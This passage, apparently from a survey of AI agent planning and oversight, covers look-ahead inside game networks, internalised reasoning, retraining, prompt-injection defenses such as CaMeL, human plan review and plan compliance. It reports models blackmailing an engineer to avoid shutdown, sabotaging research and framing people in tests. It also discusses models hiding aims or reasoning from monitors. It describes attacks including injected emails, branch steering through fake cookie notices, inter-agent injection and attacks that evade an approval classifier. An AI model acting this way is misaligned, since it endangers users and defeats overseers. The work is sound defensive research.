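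To find out whether the network uses this information, they replaced the activations at one square with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this in the tenth layer, at the square where the later move would land, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Among the other squares, leaving out the first move's own square and the altered square, the one with the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

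They also set to zero a single attention value, out of about 1.5 million, that controlled how much information passed from the later move's square to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to cut a 50% probability to 18% or less. These edits show that the network relies on the future move, but they only made its choice of move worse, whereas the Sokoban edits steered the network to a different plan.

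*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though how it does so varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solutions a chess network "forgets", and concludes that preferences learned in training override the look-ahead. A plan in the activations, like a to-do list, may therefore not determine what the network does, and an overseer who read only the look-ahead in such a position could predict the wrong move.

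### From games to language agents

Jenner and colleagues warn that their results allow no immediate conclusions about language models. They chose puzzles that are hard to solve by habit, and look-ahead may be unusually useful in chess. The network may also have learned look-ahead from explicit search, because its developers trained it to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version of the engine. The Sokoban agents were not trained to imitate searches, but their networks carry activations directly from one move to the next and have a layout that matches the grid.

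Both games also have fixed rules, a fully visible board and the same goal every time. A language agent may repair a calendar in one run and book a flight in the next, with much of the relevant information hidden until it opens a file or a page. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

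The game-playing networks also had nowhere to write a plan, so any planning had to be internal. A language agent, however, can write a plan in its context and read it back. The results from games therefore show that training can produce internal planning in a network that cannot write its plans down. Experiments on language models are needed to determine whether training also produces internal planning in a model that can.

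### Training written reasoning into the network

Developers can also use written reasoning to train a network to answer without writing its reasoning out. In a method called implicit chain of thought, they first train a model on full written solutions, then gradually remove the steps until the model has to give the answer immediately. They usually do this to save the time and computing power that each token of reasoning takes.

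Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, prove that this can work on a task that is practically impossible to learn from answers alone. The input is a string of n values, each +1 or −1. A secret set S contains k of the n positions, and the answer is the product of the values at those positions:

y = ∏ bⱼ, for all j in S.

If a guess at the set is wrong in even one position, its answers are right only half the time. Ordinary training therefore gets no signal when a guess is close, and with any realistic number of examples it does little better than chance.

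Written steps remove this difficulty. With 16 secret positions, the solution multiplies the values in pairs to get eight products, then multiplies those in pairs to get four, then two, then one. Each of the 15 steps has only two inputs, so the model can learn it separately. Training then blanks out the first round of products, then the second, then the third, and a layer of the network computes each missing round instead.

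Huang and colleagues prove that a network with log₂ k layers can learn the whole task in log₂ k stages and then answer in a single forward pass. The number of examples it needs grows only polynomially with n. In their experiment, with 30 values and 16 secret positions, the error jumped each time a round disappeared and then fell back to almost zero. The final network reached 100% accuracy on new strings.

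The proof covers a simplified network in which training changes only the attention, with other parts fixed in advance by the researchers to match the rounds of the calculation. The task also involves reasoning but no planning, because nothing in it represents a future action. Applying the same schedule to a language model would require a way to decide which steps to remove at each stage. However, Huang and colleagues note that the older method of removing steps one at a time has worked on practical reasoning tasks. They also cite research in which models wrote much shorter reasoning after learning from their own outputs. The same process may be responsible, but reasoning can also become shorter because the model has dropped useless text.

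Christiano's own proposals included such a step. He wanted to improve a model's answers through written reasoning and by dividing up tasks, then train the model to give those improved answers directly. To make this safer, he favoured rewarding actions based on an overseer's judgement of them rather than their results. The model then gets no extra reward for a plan whose merits the overseer cannot see. Even so, the reasoning the model had absorbed would no longer appear in its text.

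### Changing behaviour by retraining

An overseer can quickly delete an unwanted line from a to-do list, but can't do the same to a habit or a way of planning stored in the weights. To edit a network's plan, Bush and colleagues had to know which activations stood for which plan, and they repeated part of the edit at every step. The main alternative is to retrain the model, which changes its behaviour in every later run.

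*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used retraining to correct a serious fault in its Claude models. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The paper attributes this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which had consisted mostly of chats without tool use. As an agent, the model fell back on what its original training text had taught it to expect of AI characters, probably including those in science fiction. It misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

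Researchers retrained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime.

| Further training | Tokens of training text | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good conduct in scenarios like the tests | About 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct in such scenarios, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
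| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples of good behavior had little effect unless they included good reasons for it. The advice conversations were the most effective training data for their size, although in them the user faced the dilemma and the model took no actions. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The rate rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

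Training on close copies of the tests carried over less well to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not receive it, so success on the tests was a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. The effect of retraining also depends on what the weights already contain. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models, each on documents about a different set of principles. They then gave both models the same training in good behaviour, and the models generalized different values from it.

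Retraining can therefore change conduct well beyond the examples used, without anyone having to locate a plan. But developers can judge the result only by testing, and a model that hid its aims during tests would pass. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits cannot rule out catastrophic actions in some untested scenario. They also do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its rewards encourage cheating. This limit is serious if the critic of 2023 was right about end-to-end training, because the process that moved planning into the network could also teach it the wrong goal.

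### The reply that unwritten reasoning is short

Some who disagreed with the critic doubted that a language model could do much planning without writing. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can complete only a limited number of steps that each depend on the one before. To go further, the model has to write something down. They cited experiments in which models were unreliable at combining even two facts internally. If unwritten reasoning is that weak, a model would have to work out an elaborate deception in text, where a monitor could find it.

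The limit applies to steps that depend on one another, not to the total amount of computation. Huang and colleagues' network fits 15 multiplications into four layers because it does many of them in parallel, and the chess network considers moves well into the future in a single pass. A model might also get around the limit by hiding intermediate results in innocent-looking text, a practice called steganography. The critic expected training to encourage this, but others thought paraphrasing the text with a second model would remove most hidden messages.

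How much protection the limit gives depends on how many dependent steps the plan requires. Slipping a known security flaw into the calendar patch may take only a few. Concealing that flaw through hundreds of tool calls, while users ask questions and other programs change the code, would probably take many more. Measuring how many such steps current models can complete without writing them down would show which of these plans a monitor could expect to find in the text.

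## The view that ordinary software should hold and enforce the plan

A language model can depart from its plan whether the plan is in its text or in its network. Security researchers have therefore argued that ordinary software should hold the plan and enforce it, at least for steps that could do harm. An overseer then needs to know less about the model, because the software blocks any action outside the plan.

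A plan in a model's context is only advice, which the model may not follow. When Oota and colleagues gave models their own written plans in context, the models carried out the steps in order in fewer than half of the runs on three of four benchmarks. Such departures may be harmless if the model is still working on the assigned task. Prompt injection is more dangerous because it puts an attacker's instructions into the same context as the plan.

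In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", traces the problem to how models receive text. The user's request and the contents of an email arrive in a single stream of tokens, and nobody knows a reliable way to make a model obey instructions in one part of the stream and ignore them in another. Developers can train models or filters to recognise attacks, but Willison thinks even a filter that catches 99% of them fails as security, because attackers will search for the other 1%.

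In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) conclude that once an agent has read untrusted text, the surrounding system should make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can guarantee this, so their designs limit what an agent can do.

### Fixing the steps before the agent reads untrusted text

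In the plan-then-execute design, the model writes a list of tool calls using only the user's request. The scaffold then runs the list, and nothing the tools return can change it. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* describes the principle as planning in a trusted state, then keeping the plan fixed while the agent handles material that may be hostile.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to their boss, John Doe. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' version, the plan has two calls, one to read today's calendar and one to send an email to John's address. An attacker who has planted an entry in the calendar cannot make the assistant delete files or write to someone else, because the plan contains no such call. The attacker can still change what John reads, since the body of the email comes from the calendar. The design also does not protect against hostile text in the request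 itself, which the user might have pasted from a website.

Plan-then-execute suits tasks whose steps the model can list in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues match it to three of their ten sample applications: a file assistant, a database agent, and an email and calendar assistant. They do not match it to their software engineering agent. An agent fixing the 29 February crash, for example, cannot name the file it will edit until it has searched the project, and an attacker may have written some of what it finds there.

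### CaMeL

In 2023, Willison proposed a way for an agent to use untrusted text without letting the text determine its actions. A privileged model plans and can call tools, but it never receives untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. When the quarantined model extracts an address from an email, the software stores the address under a label that the privileged model can use without seeing the address itself.

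In a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in this design and described CaMeL, a system that closes it. Suppose a user wants to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes may trick the quarantined model into returning a different address. The agent then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each piece of data came from.

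Willison illustrates CaMeL with a request to find Bob's address in the user's latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The privileged model receives the request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, a widely used programming language. In simplified form, the program is:

```
mail    = read_latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Bob's address?", mail)
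send_email(to=address, body="Reminder: meeting tomorrow")
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email, stores it as `mail` and records that the content came from an untrusted source.
3. The interpreter passes `mail` to the quarantined model, which has to return something in the form of an email address. The interpreter stores the result as `address` and marks it as untrusted too, because it derives from `mail`.
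4. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a rule. If the user's policy lists the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

Suppose an attacker wrote the latest email, and it tells the assistant to forward the user's whole inbox to a strange address. The privileged model never reads the email, so the program doesn't get a forwarding step. The quarantined model reads it but cannot send anything. It may still return the attacker's address as Bob's. The rule in step 4 then stops the program, and the user has to notice that the address is wrong.

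Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the property that protects the inbox control-flow integrity. In a ReAct agent, the model chooses each action from a context that includes every earlier tool result. In CaMeL, the privileged model produces a program P from the user's request u and trusted descriptions e of the tools. The program then determines each tool call aₜ from the results r of the earlier calls:

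P = f(u, e), and aₜ = P(r₁, …, rₜ₋₁).

Untrusted results can influence which branch of the program runs and which values it passes on, but they cannot add a branch, because the privileged model finishes writing the program before the first result arrives.

The rules about data serve a separate purpose. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares them with a sandbox, which confines a program to certain files and connections. If a sandbox allows email, a hijacked agent can still send out secrets in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message based on where its contents came from. But someone has to write these rules and keep them up to date, and Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that this burdens users.

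CaMeL applies its rules while the program runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises CaMeL's use of Python because some of the language's features make it hard to tell in advance where data can flow. It recommends a simpler language with bounded loops and plain conditions. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends CaMeL with checks on the plan before it runs. It uses temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must never happen and what must eventually happen during a run.

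### Attack rates and lost tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured CaMeL's effect on five models. They adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks involving email, banking, workplace chat and travel, in which the tools may return an attacker's instructions. In their version, a coordinating agent hands parts of each task to specialised agents. They tested each model on 949 attacked runs in each arrangement.

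| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Almost all the improvement came from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against concluding that strong models no longer need it, because the benchmark's attacks may be too weak. They cite large-scale tests in which attackers adapted to their targets and had some success against every frontier model. They also ran CaMeL without any rules about data, so the table measures the effect of fixing the program, not of checks such as the one on Bob's address.

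CaMeL's security measures lowered the success rate on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One reason is that the privileged model has to write code to process a tool's output before it has seen any. To get reasonable results, Peters-Gill and colleagues first had to add a full description of every tool's output format. The smaller loss for stronger models suggests that the loss will shrink further, but it is still hard to persuade users who have never suffered an attack to accept an agent that fails one task in eight for the sake of security.

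### How untrusted text becomes an instruction

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the point where one agent instructs another. In a demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications. A database agent fetched the applications, one of which contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. Neither the coordinator's planner nor the database agent's planner saw this text. But the coordinator's program inserted the summary into its request to a third agent that handled messages. The third agent treated that request as a trusted instruction from its user, so its privileged model read the attacker's sentence and added a step to its own program to send an email.

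Every agent had followed its plan, but the system as a whole had still leaked the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Under mild assumptions about what agents can ask of one another, any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted tool lacks control-flow integrity, even if each agent has it individually.

Their extension, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, which the receiving planner reads, and the other carries data, which the planner can only pass on by name. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The extension lowered task success on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points, or 0.85 for the two strongest models. Even then, an attacker who can write to the place where the scaffold stores a fixed plan can insert steps.

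### Surprises

A program written in advance has to allow for whatever the agent may encounter. This is manageable when tools return tidy data, but much harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen, where pop-ups appear and buttons move. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* by having the planner write a large tree of possibilities. At each point in the plan, a quarantined model describes the screen, another call checks a prediction such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and the answer selects the next branch.

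The resulting plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. Roughly half of a plan's steps never ran in a given attempt. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the design kept at most 57% of frontier models' performance, although it improved some small open models by up to 19%.

Such plans are also open to an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Because cookie notices are common, an attacker can guess that the plan contains a step for dismissing them. The attacker puts a fake notice inside an advertisement, the quarantined model reports a cookie notice, and the agent clicks through to a malicious site without departing from the plan. Rules about data are little help here, because the same click command may close a window or delete a file, depending on what is at that point on the screen.

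The alternative is to revise the plan when something unexpected happens. The system Fides gets one action at a time from its planner but hides the contents of tool results from it, so the plan can grow without exposing the planner to untrusted text. Microsoft's Magentic-UI, a research prototype for web tasks, writes a new plan and submits it to the user for approval. On WebGames, a set of difficult browser puzzles, it had to replan in 52.9% of tasks when running by itself. If replanning is that common in ordinary use, the user's approval provides much of the protection that the fixed plan was supposed to provide.

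Some tasks can't be planned safely in advance because the steps are in the untrusted text. For example, a bug report may list the actions that make a calendar app crash, and the agent has to follow them to reproduce the fault. Foerster and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limit of separating the planner from the data.

### Who writes the plan, and how much each step allows

These designs assume that the planner works in the user's interest. Foerster and colleagues state this assumption directly. The attacker they consider can change what appears on the screen but cannot tamper with the planner. If the planner itself has bad aims, the interpreter will run its harmful program as faithfully as it would a helpful one.

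Fixing the plan still helps somewhat against such a model. The complete program exists before anything runs, so a person or a monitor can inspect it, whereas a ReAct agent may not have chosen its tenth action when it takes its first. The planner also doesn't see the user's files, which makes it harder to tailor a scheme to their contents. The rules about data apply no matter who wrote the program, so a line that copied Bob's reminder to an unknown address would trigger the same check as one that sent it to an injected address. These protections are weaker when every action involved in the harm is permitted. For example, the check would let the planner send a trusted colleague something the user wanted kept private.

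Another weakness is that a binding plan with large steps can leave most of the real decisions to the model. A plan for the calendar repair may permit the agent to run the test suite. Tests are programs, and the agent may have just written them, so this one permission can cover almost anything the computer allows. Many developers grant permissions this broad. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had a rule that let it run any command without asking. Another 43% had rules that allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent.

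### People reviewing plans

These systems tend to end up asking a person to check a suspicious address, a new plan or a powerful command. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested how well people do such checks. They recruited 347 people online and analysed the results of 248, after excluding those who failed attention checks and a few outliers. Each participant completed six simulated everyday tasks with an agent based on GPT-3.5. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three had plausible flaws. Some participants could edit the plans, some could check and correct each action as the agent worked, some could do both, and some could do neither.

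People trusted the flawed plans about as often as the correct ones. Among participants who could not edit, between 79% and 97% said they trusted a given flawed plan to produce the right outcome, compared with 81% to 97% for a correct plan. The average was about 87% in both cases.

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. The table compares their plans and results with those of people who could not edit. Ranges cover the groups with and without control over individual actions.

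| Task | Plan quality without editing (1 to 5) | Plan quality with editing | Correct result without editing | Correct result with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10–13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 | 72–78% | 66–75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 42–44% | 36–52% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 89–95% | 75–82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 91–98% | 90–92% |
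| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6–23% | 3–22% |

Editing clearly helped only with the currency task. The plan for that task put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one of them. The tutorial had explained this rule, but someone reading the plan as ordinary English would have found nothing missing. In the other tasks, editing left plan quality unchanged or lowered it, and in the alarm task it also led to significantly more wrong results.

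Control over individual actions helped more in one case. The plan for the trip was correct, but the agent often selected an itinerary that did not match the request. People who could step in at that point succeeded in 22% to 23% of cases, compared with 3% to 6% for those who could not. A concrete itinerary may be easier to judge than a general plan. Approving a plan also left much of the outcome undecided. The study by He and colleagues found that about a third of executions with a perfect plan still went wrong, mostly because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action.

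GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, and the online workers in the simulation had little to lose beyond bonuses of five pence. The study is stronger evidence of how people read plans than of how often agents write bad ones. Better models will make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable reaction. Their system shows the user an editable list of steps and does nothing until the user accepts it. In hour-long sessions with 12 people, participants often edited the plan, usually to add personal preferences, and many liked having that control. The agent did not always act on their edits. One participant noticed that it was looking for aquarium prices on an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway. The researchers planted no errors in the plans, so the sessions do not show how many errors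 people would catch.

In a larger test of Magentic-UI, another language model played the user on 162 research questions, with access to notes on how to solve each one. The agent's success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. This shows that a well-informed partner can help an agent, but the simulated user supplied the final answer itself in 18% of tasks, and few real reviewers have a solution to consult.

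Mozannar and colleagues point out that a list of steps in ordinary language is easy to read but cannot express much, while a Python program can express almost anything but is harder for users to understand. This tradeoff affects every design in which people approve an enforced plan. CaMeL needs a program because an interpreter cannot reliably enforce a vague sentence, but few users could check a program with 213 lines and 40 branches before their agent opened a browser.

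### Plan modes in coding agents

Several coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent presents a plan and the user accepts it or asks for changes before work starts. Accepting the plan authorises the work but does not turn the plan into a program that limits what the agent does.

Users do engage with these plans. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, but only 3% of its requests for a single action. People may reject a sound plan because they want something else, so the 39% does not measure how often they catch errors. *Waypoint* (2026) tested whether a special tool for reviewing plans would lead people to revise them more than a coding agent's own plan mode does. Fourteen participants spent longer in the new tool's planning stage and two spent longer in plan mode, yet participants started 21 rounds of revision with each. A better display may encourage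 people to spend more time on a plan without leading them to revise it more often.

### Approving one action at a time

People who approve each action can catch what a plan leaves unspecified, but they have to pay constant attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop looking closely at what they approve.

Anthropic measured the effect with 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic published the result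 to support a product that replaces manual approval. But manual approval would still be a weak safeguard even if real users were several times more careful.

Developers' accounts are consistent with this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked about seven types of action, including running destructive commands and reading secret files, and 64% of the developers said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that was not significant. Reviewing the code does not reveal everything an agent did, since a command that copied a password may leave no trace in the finished patch.

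Of the developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they heard of and how many requests they approved. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to review requests less closely. Those who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of changes, were less likely to approve several of the riskier actions without close review.

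Attentive reviewers also need an accurate description of the action. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an early study in which the most common agent error was a mismatch between the action the agent described and the one it carried out. A scaffold can avoid part of this problem by showing the exact command instead of the model's summary, but many users will find the command harder to understand.

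Anthropic responded by replacing the reviewer with a model. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans have started in auto mode by default. In this mode, an AI classifier examines each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, and its performance did not decline as sessions grew longer. In a separate test with 720 injection attempts per model, none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. The average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even without permission checks, so most of that resistance came from the models themselves.

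The classifier is a far better reviewer than the testers were, but it does not provide the guarantee that advocates of enforcement wanted. It missed 11% of the dangerous commands and 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed to defeat it. A planner with bad aims could search for actions that it misses, as Willison's attacker could. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

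Some designs reduce the number of decisions anyone has to make. Magentic-UI's developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent can scroll a page without approval but needs the user's approval to upload a file, and a model judges uncertain cases, such as clicking a button. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects. Ordinary software can provide much of this by keeping backups and restricting access, without predicting what the model will do. It cannot undo sending an email or leaking a password, so those actions still need a binding rule or an attentive reviewer.

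## Do agents carry out the plans they write?

A coding agent can depart from the plan that a user accepts in plan mode. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 show how closely agents' actions match their plans. In each study, researchers also changed the plan, or how the scaffold used it, to see what difference that made. This is necessary because an agent can take the planned steps by default, without using the plan.

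### Scoring a coding agent against its plan

Liu and colleagues measured how closely coding agents follow the four-step procedure from the calendar example: navigation, reproduction, patching and validation. They used SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold with such a plan in its system prompt, so the developers, not the agent, wrote the plan. They collected 21,120 trajectories from four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software, and the harder SWE-bench Pro.

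A program labelled each action with a phase. Opening a file counts as navigation, for example. Writing a new test counts as reproduction if it comes before the first edit to the code, and as validation if it comes after. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with the program's.

Liu and colleagues then computed four scores, each at most 1. Let Φ be the set of the plan's m phases, and let A be the set of phases that appear in the trajectory.

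- Phase compliance is the share of planned phases that appear at all: PPC = |Φ ∩ A| / |Φ|.
- Order compliance is the share of planned phases that first appear in the right relative order: POC = LIS(i₁, …, iₘ) / m. Here iₖ is the step at which the k-th planned phase first appears. LIS is the length of the longest increasing sequence that one can get by deleting some of these numbers.
- Phase fidelity falls when the agent adds kinds of action that are not in the plan: PPF = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ A|.
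- Overall compliance is the geometric mean of the other three: PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3).

In one trajectory, the agent wrote and ran tests for four steps before it looked at the code. Navigation first appeared at step 5, reproduction at step 1, patching at step 8 and validation at step 10. Only navigation is out of order, so three of the four phases follow the planned sequence and POC is 0.75. All four phases appear and the agent added no others, so PPC and PPF are both 1. Overall compliance is the cube root of 0.75, or about 0.91.

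In another trajectory, the agent read code for three steps, patched it in the fourth and submitted the result without writing a test. It skipped two of the four phases, so PPC and POC are both 0.5, while PPF is 1. The geometric mean of the three scores still puts overall compliance at about 0.63 (the cube root of 0.25), although the agent did only half of what the plan required. Neither this agent nor the one that scored 0.91 fixed its bug.

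Under the standard plan, Devstral-small consistently went through the phases in order but added other actions, such as running the project's existing tests. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing but often skipped or reordered phases. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs, where the bug report probably contained enough information to find the fault. It stayed closer to the plan on hard bugs.

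Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan significantly more closely in runs that fixed the bug than in runs that did not. DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear difference. GPT-5 mini's compliance scores were slightly higher in its failed runs, probably because it keeps to the plan on hard bugs, which it is less likely to fix. A high compliance score is therefore weak evidence that a repair is correct.

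### Removing, adding and repeating steps

All four models fixed fewer bugs when the prompt contained no plan. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini fixed only slightly fewer and still followed much of the standard procedure, although GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug. The DeepSeek models mostly went straight from reading code to patching it, and DeepSeek-R1 fixed far fewer bugs than it did with a plan.

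So an agent's compliance with a plan can be a poor measure of how much the plan influences it. Devstral-small complied closely but would have done much the same without the plan. DeepSeek-R1 complied poorly, yet its results were much worse without the plan. An overseer who only compared the agents' actions with the plan would overestimate its influence on Devstral-small and underestimate its influence on DeepSeek-R1.

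Each model also fixed some bugs only when it had no plan. After Liu and colleagues repeated the standard runs to filter out chance, 4 to 16 such bugs remained per model. With the standard plan, the model wrote a faulty reproduction test and kept trying to pass it, whereas without the plan it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Liu and colleagues warn that some of these solutions may have been in the models' training data.

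Overall, agents did worse with a plan that was missing a phase than with no plan. When the plan left out reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still often wrote a failing test first because they had been trained to, but they did so less consistently than with no plan and fixed notably fewer bugs. GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan left out validation, because it relies on that phase to catch and revise bad patches. A user who approves the plan "find the leap-year check, fix it, run the tests", which omits reproduction, might therefore get a worse repair than one who gives the agent no plan.

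DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to interpret. When the plan left out reproduction, the model wrote tool calls in the wrong format on 349 bugs, and many of these runs ended early. These are errors in using the scaffold, so they are weak evidence about how the model treats plans.

Adding sensible steps to the plan did not help either. Liu and colleagues told the agents to run the project's existing tests at the start and end. This made little difference to Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which already ran those tests unprompted. DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs, probably because long test results early in the run led it to start setting up the test environment. A final step for summarising the changes had almost no effect, except on DeepSeek-R1, which again produced malformed tool calls.

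Another version of the plan put the patch before the reproduction test. Devstral-small usually kept the order it had learned in training, with the test first, instead of following the prompt. Its average order score on the bugs it fixed was 0.75, which is what an agent gets if it completes all four phases but leaves these two in their original order.

Repeating the standard plan every five steps was the only change that helped all four models fix more bugs. It kept them from doing irrelevant work, such as exploring unrelated folders. This supports the explanation that a plan loses influence as the context fills with error messages and file contents. However, DeepSeek-V3's compliance score rose while the other models' scores stayed about the same. The reminders may have kept those other models focused within each phase, which the scores do not measure.

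On SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average across all the plan settings. The DeepSeek models alternated between reading and patching, often without validating a patch. The estimate is rough because Liu and colleagues included only the 31 bugs that at least one model could fix with the standard plan. Still, it suggests that agents follow a general plan less closely on harder tasks, where an overseer probably needs the plan more.

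### Plans that agents write for themselves

A model might follow its own plan more closely than one written by a developer, because it can write a plan that suits the task and the way it usually works. Oota and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on four benchmarks. ALFWorld has household tasks in a text simulation, Mind2Web and WebArena have tasks on websites, and SWE-bench Verified has bug fixes of the kind Liu and colleagues used.

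When the plan is only in the context, the ReAct loop runs for up to 24 actions. A program then tries to match each step of the plan to an action. It counts the plan as preserved if all the steps it can check appear in the order the model wrote them, with any number of extra actions in between. The table shows how often the models preserved their plans, with ranges covering the three models.

| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
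|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

Oota and colleagues' abstract gives plan preservation rates of 22–45% for three of the benchmarks. Their full results include a lower rate, 12.1% for Gemma on SWE-bench Verified, where the best of the three models preserved its plan in only about a quarter of runs.

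Longer plans would fail more often even if agents were equally reliable at every step. If an agent carries out each step with probability q, independently of the others, it completes a plan of n steps with probability qⁿ. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek preserved 37% of plans with four or five steps, which corresponds to a q of about 0.8. The same q predicts 24% for plans with six or seven steps, close to the 21% that Oota and colleagues observed. Gemma preserved 50% of the shorter plans, which predicts 36% for the longer ones, but it preserved only 5%. That drop is larger than a constant error rate can explain. The longer plans may belong to harder tasks, and the limit of 24 actions leaves them fewer spare actions.

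The models were especially bad at preserving plans with subgoals nested inside larger goals, and on ALFWorld they preserved between 1% and 11% of them. In a ReAct loop, no part of the scaffold tracks which subgoal the agent is working on.

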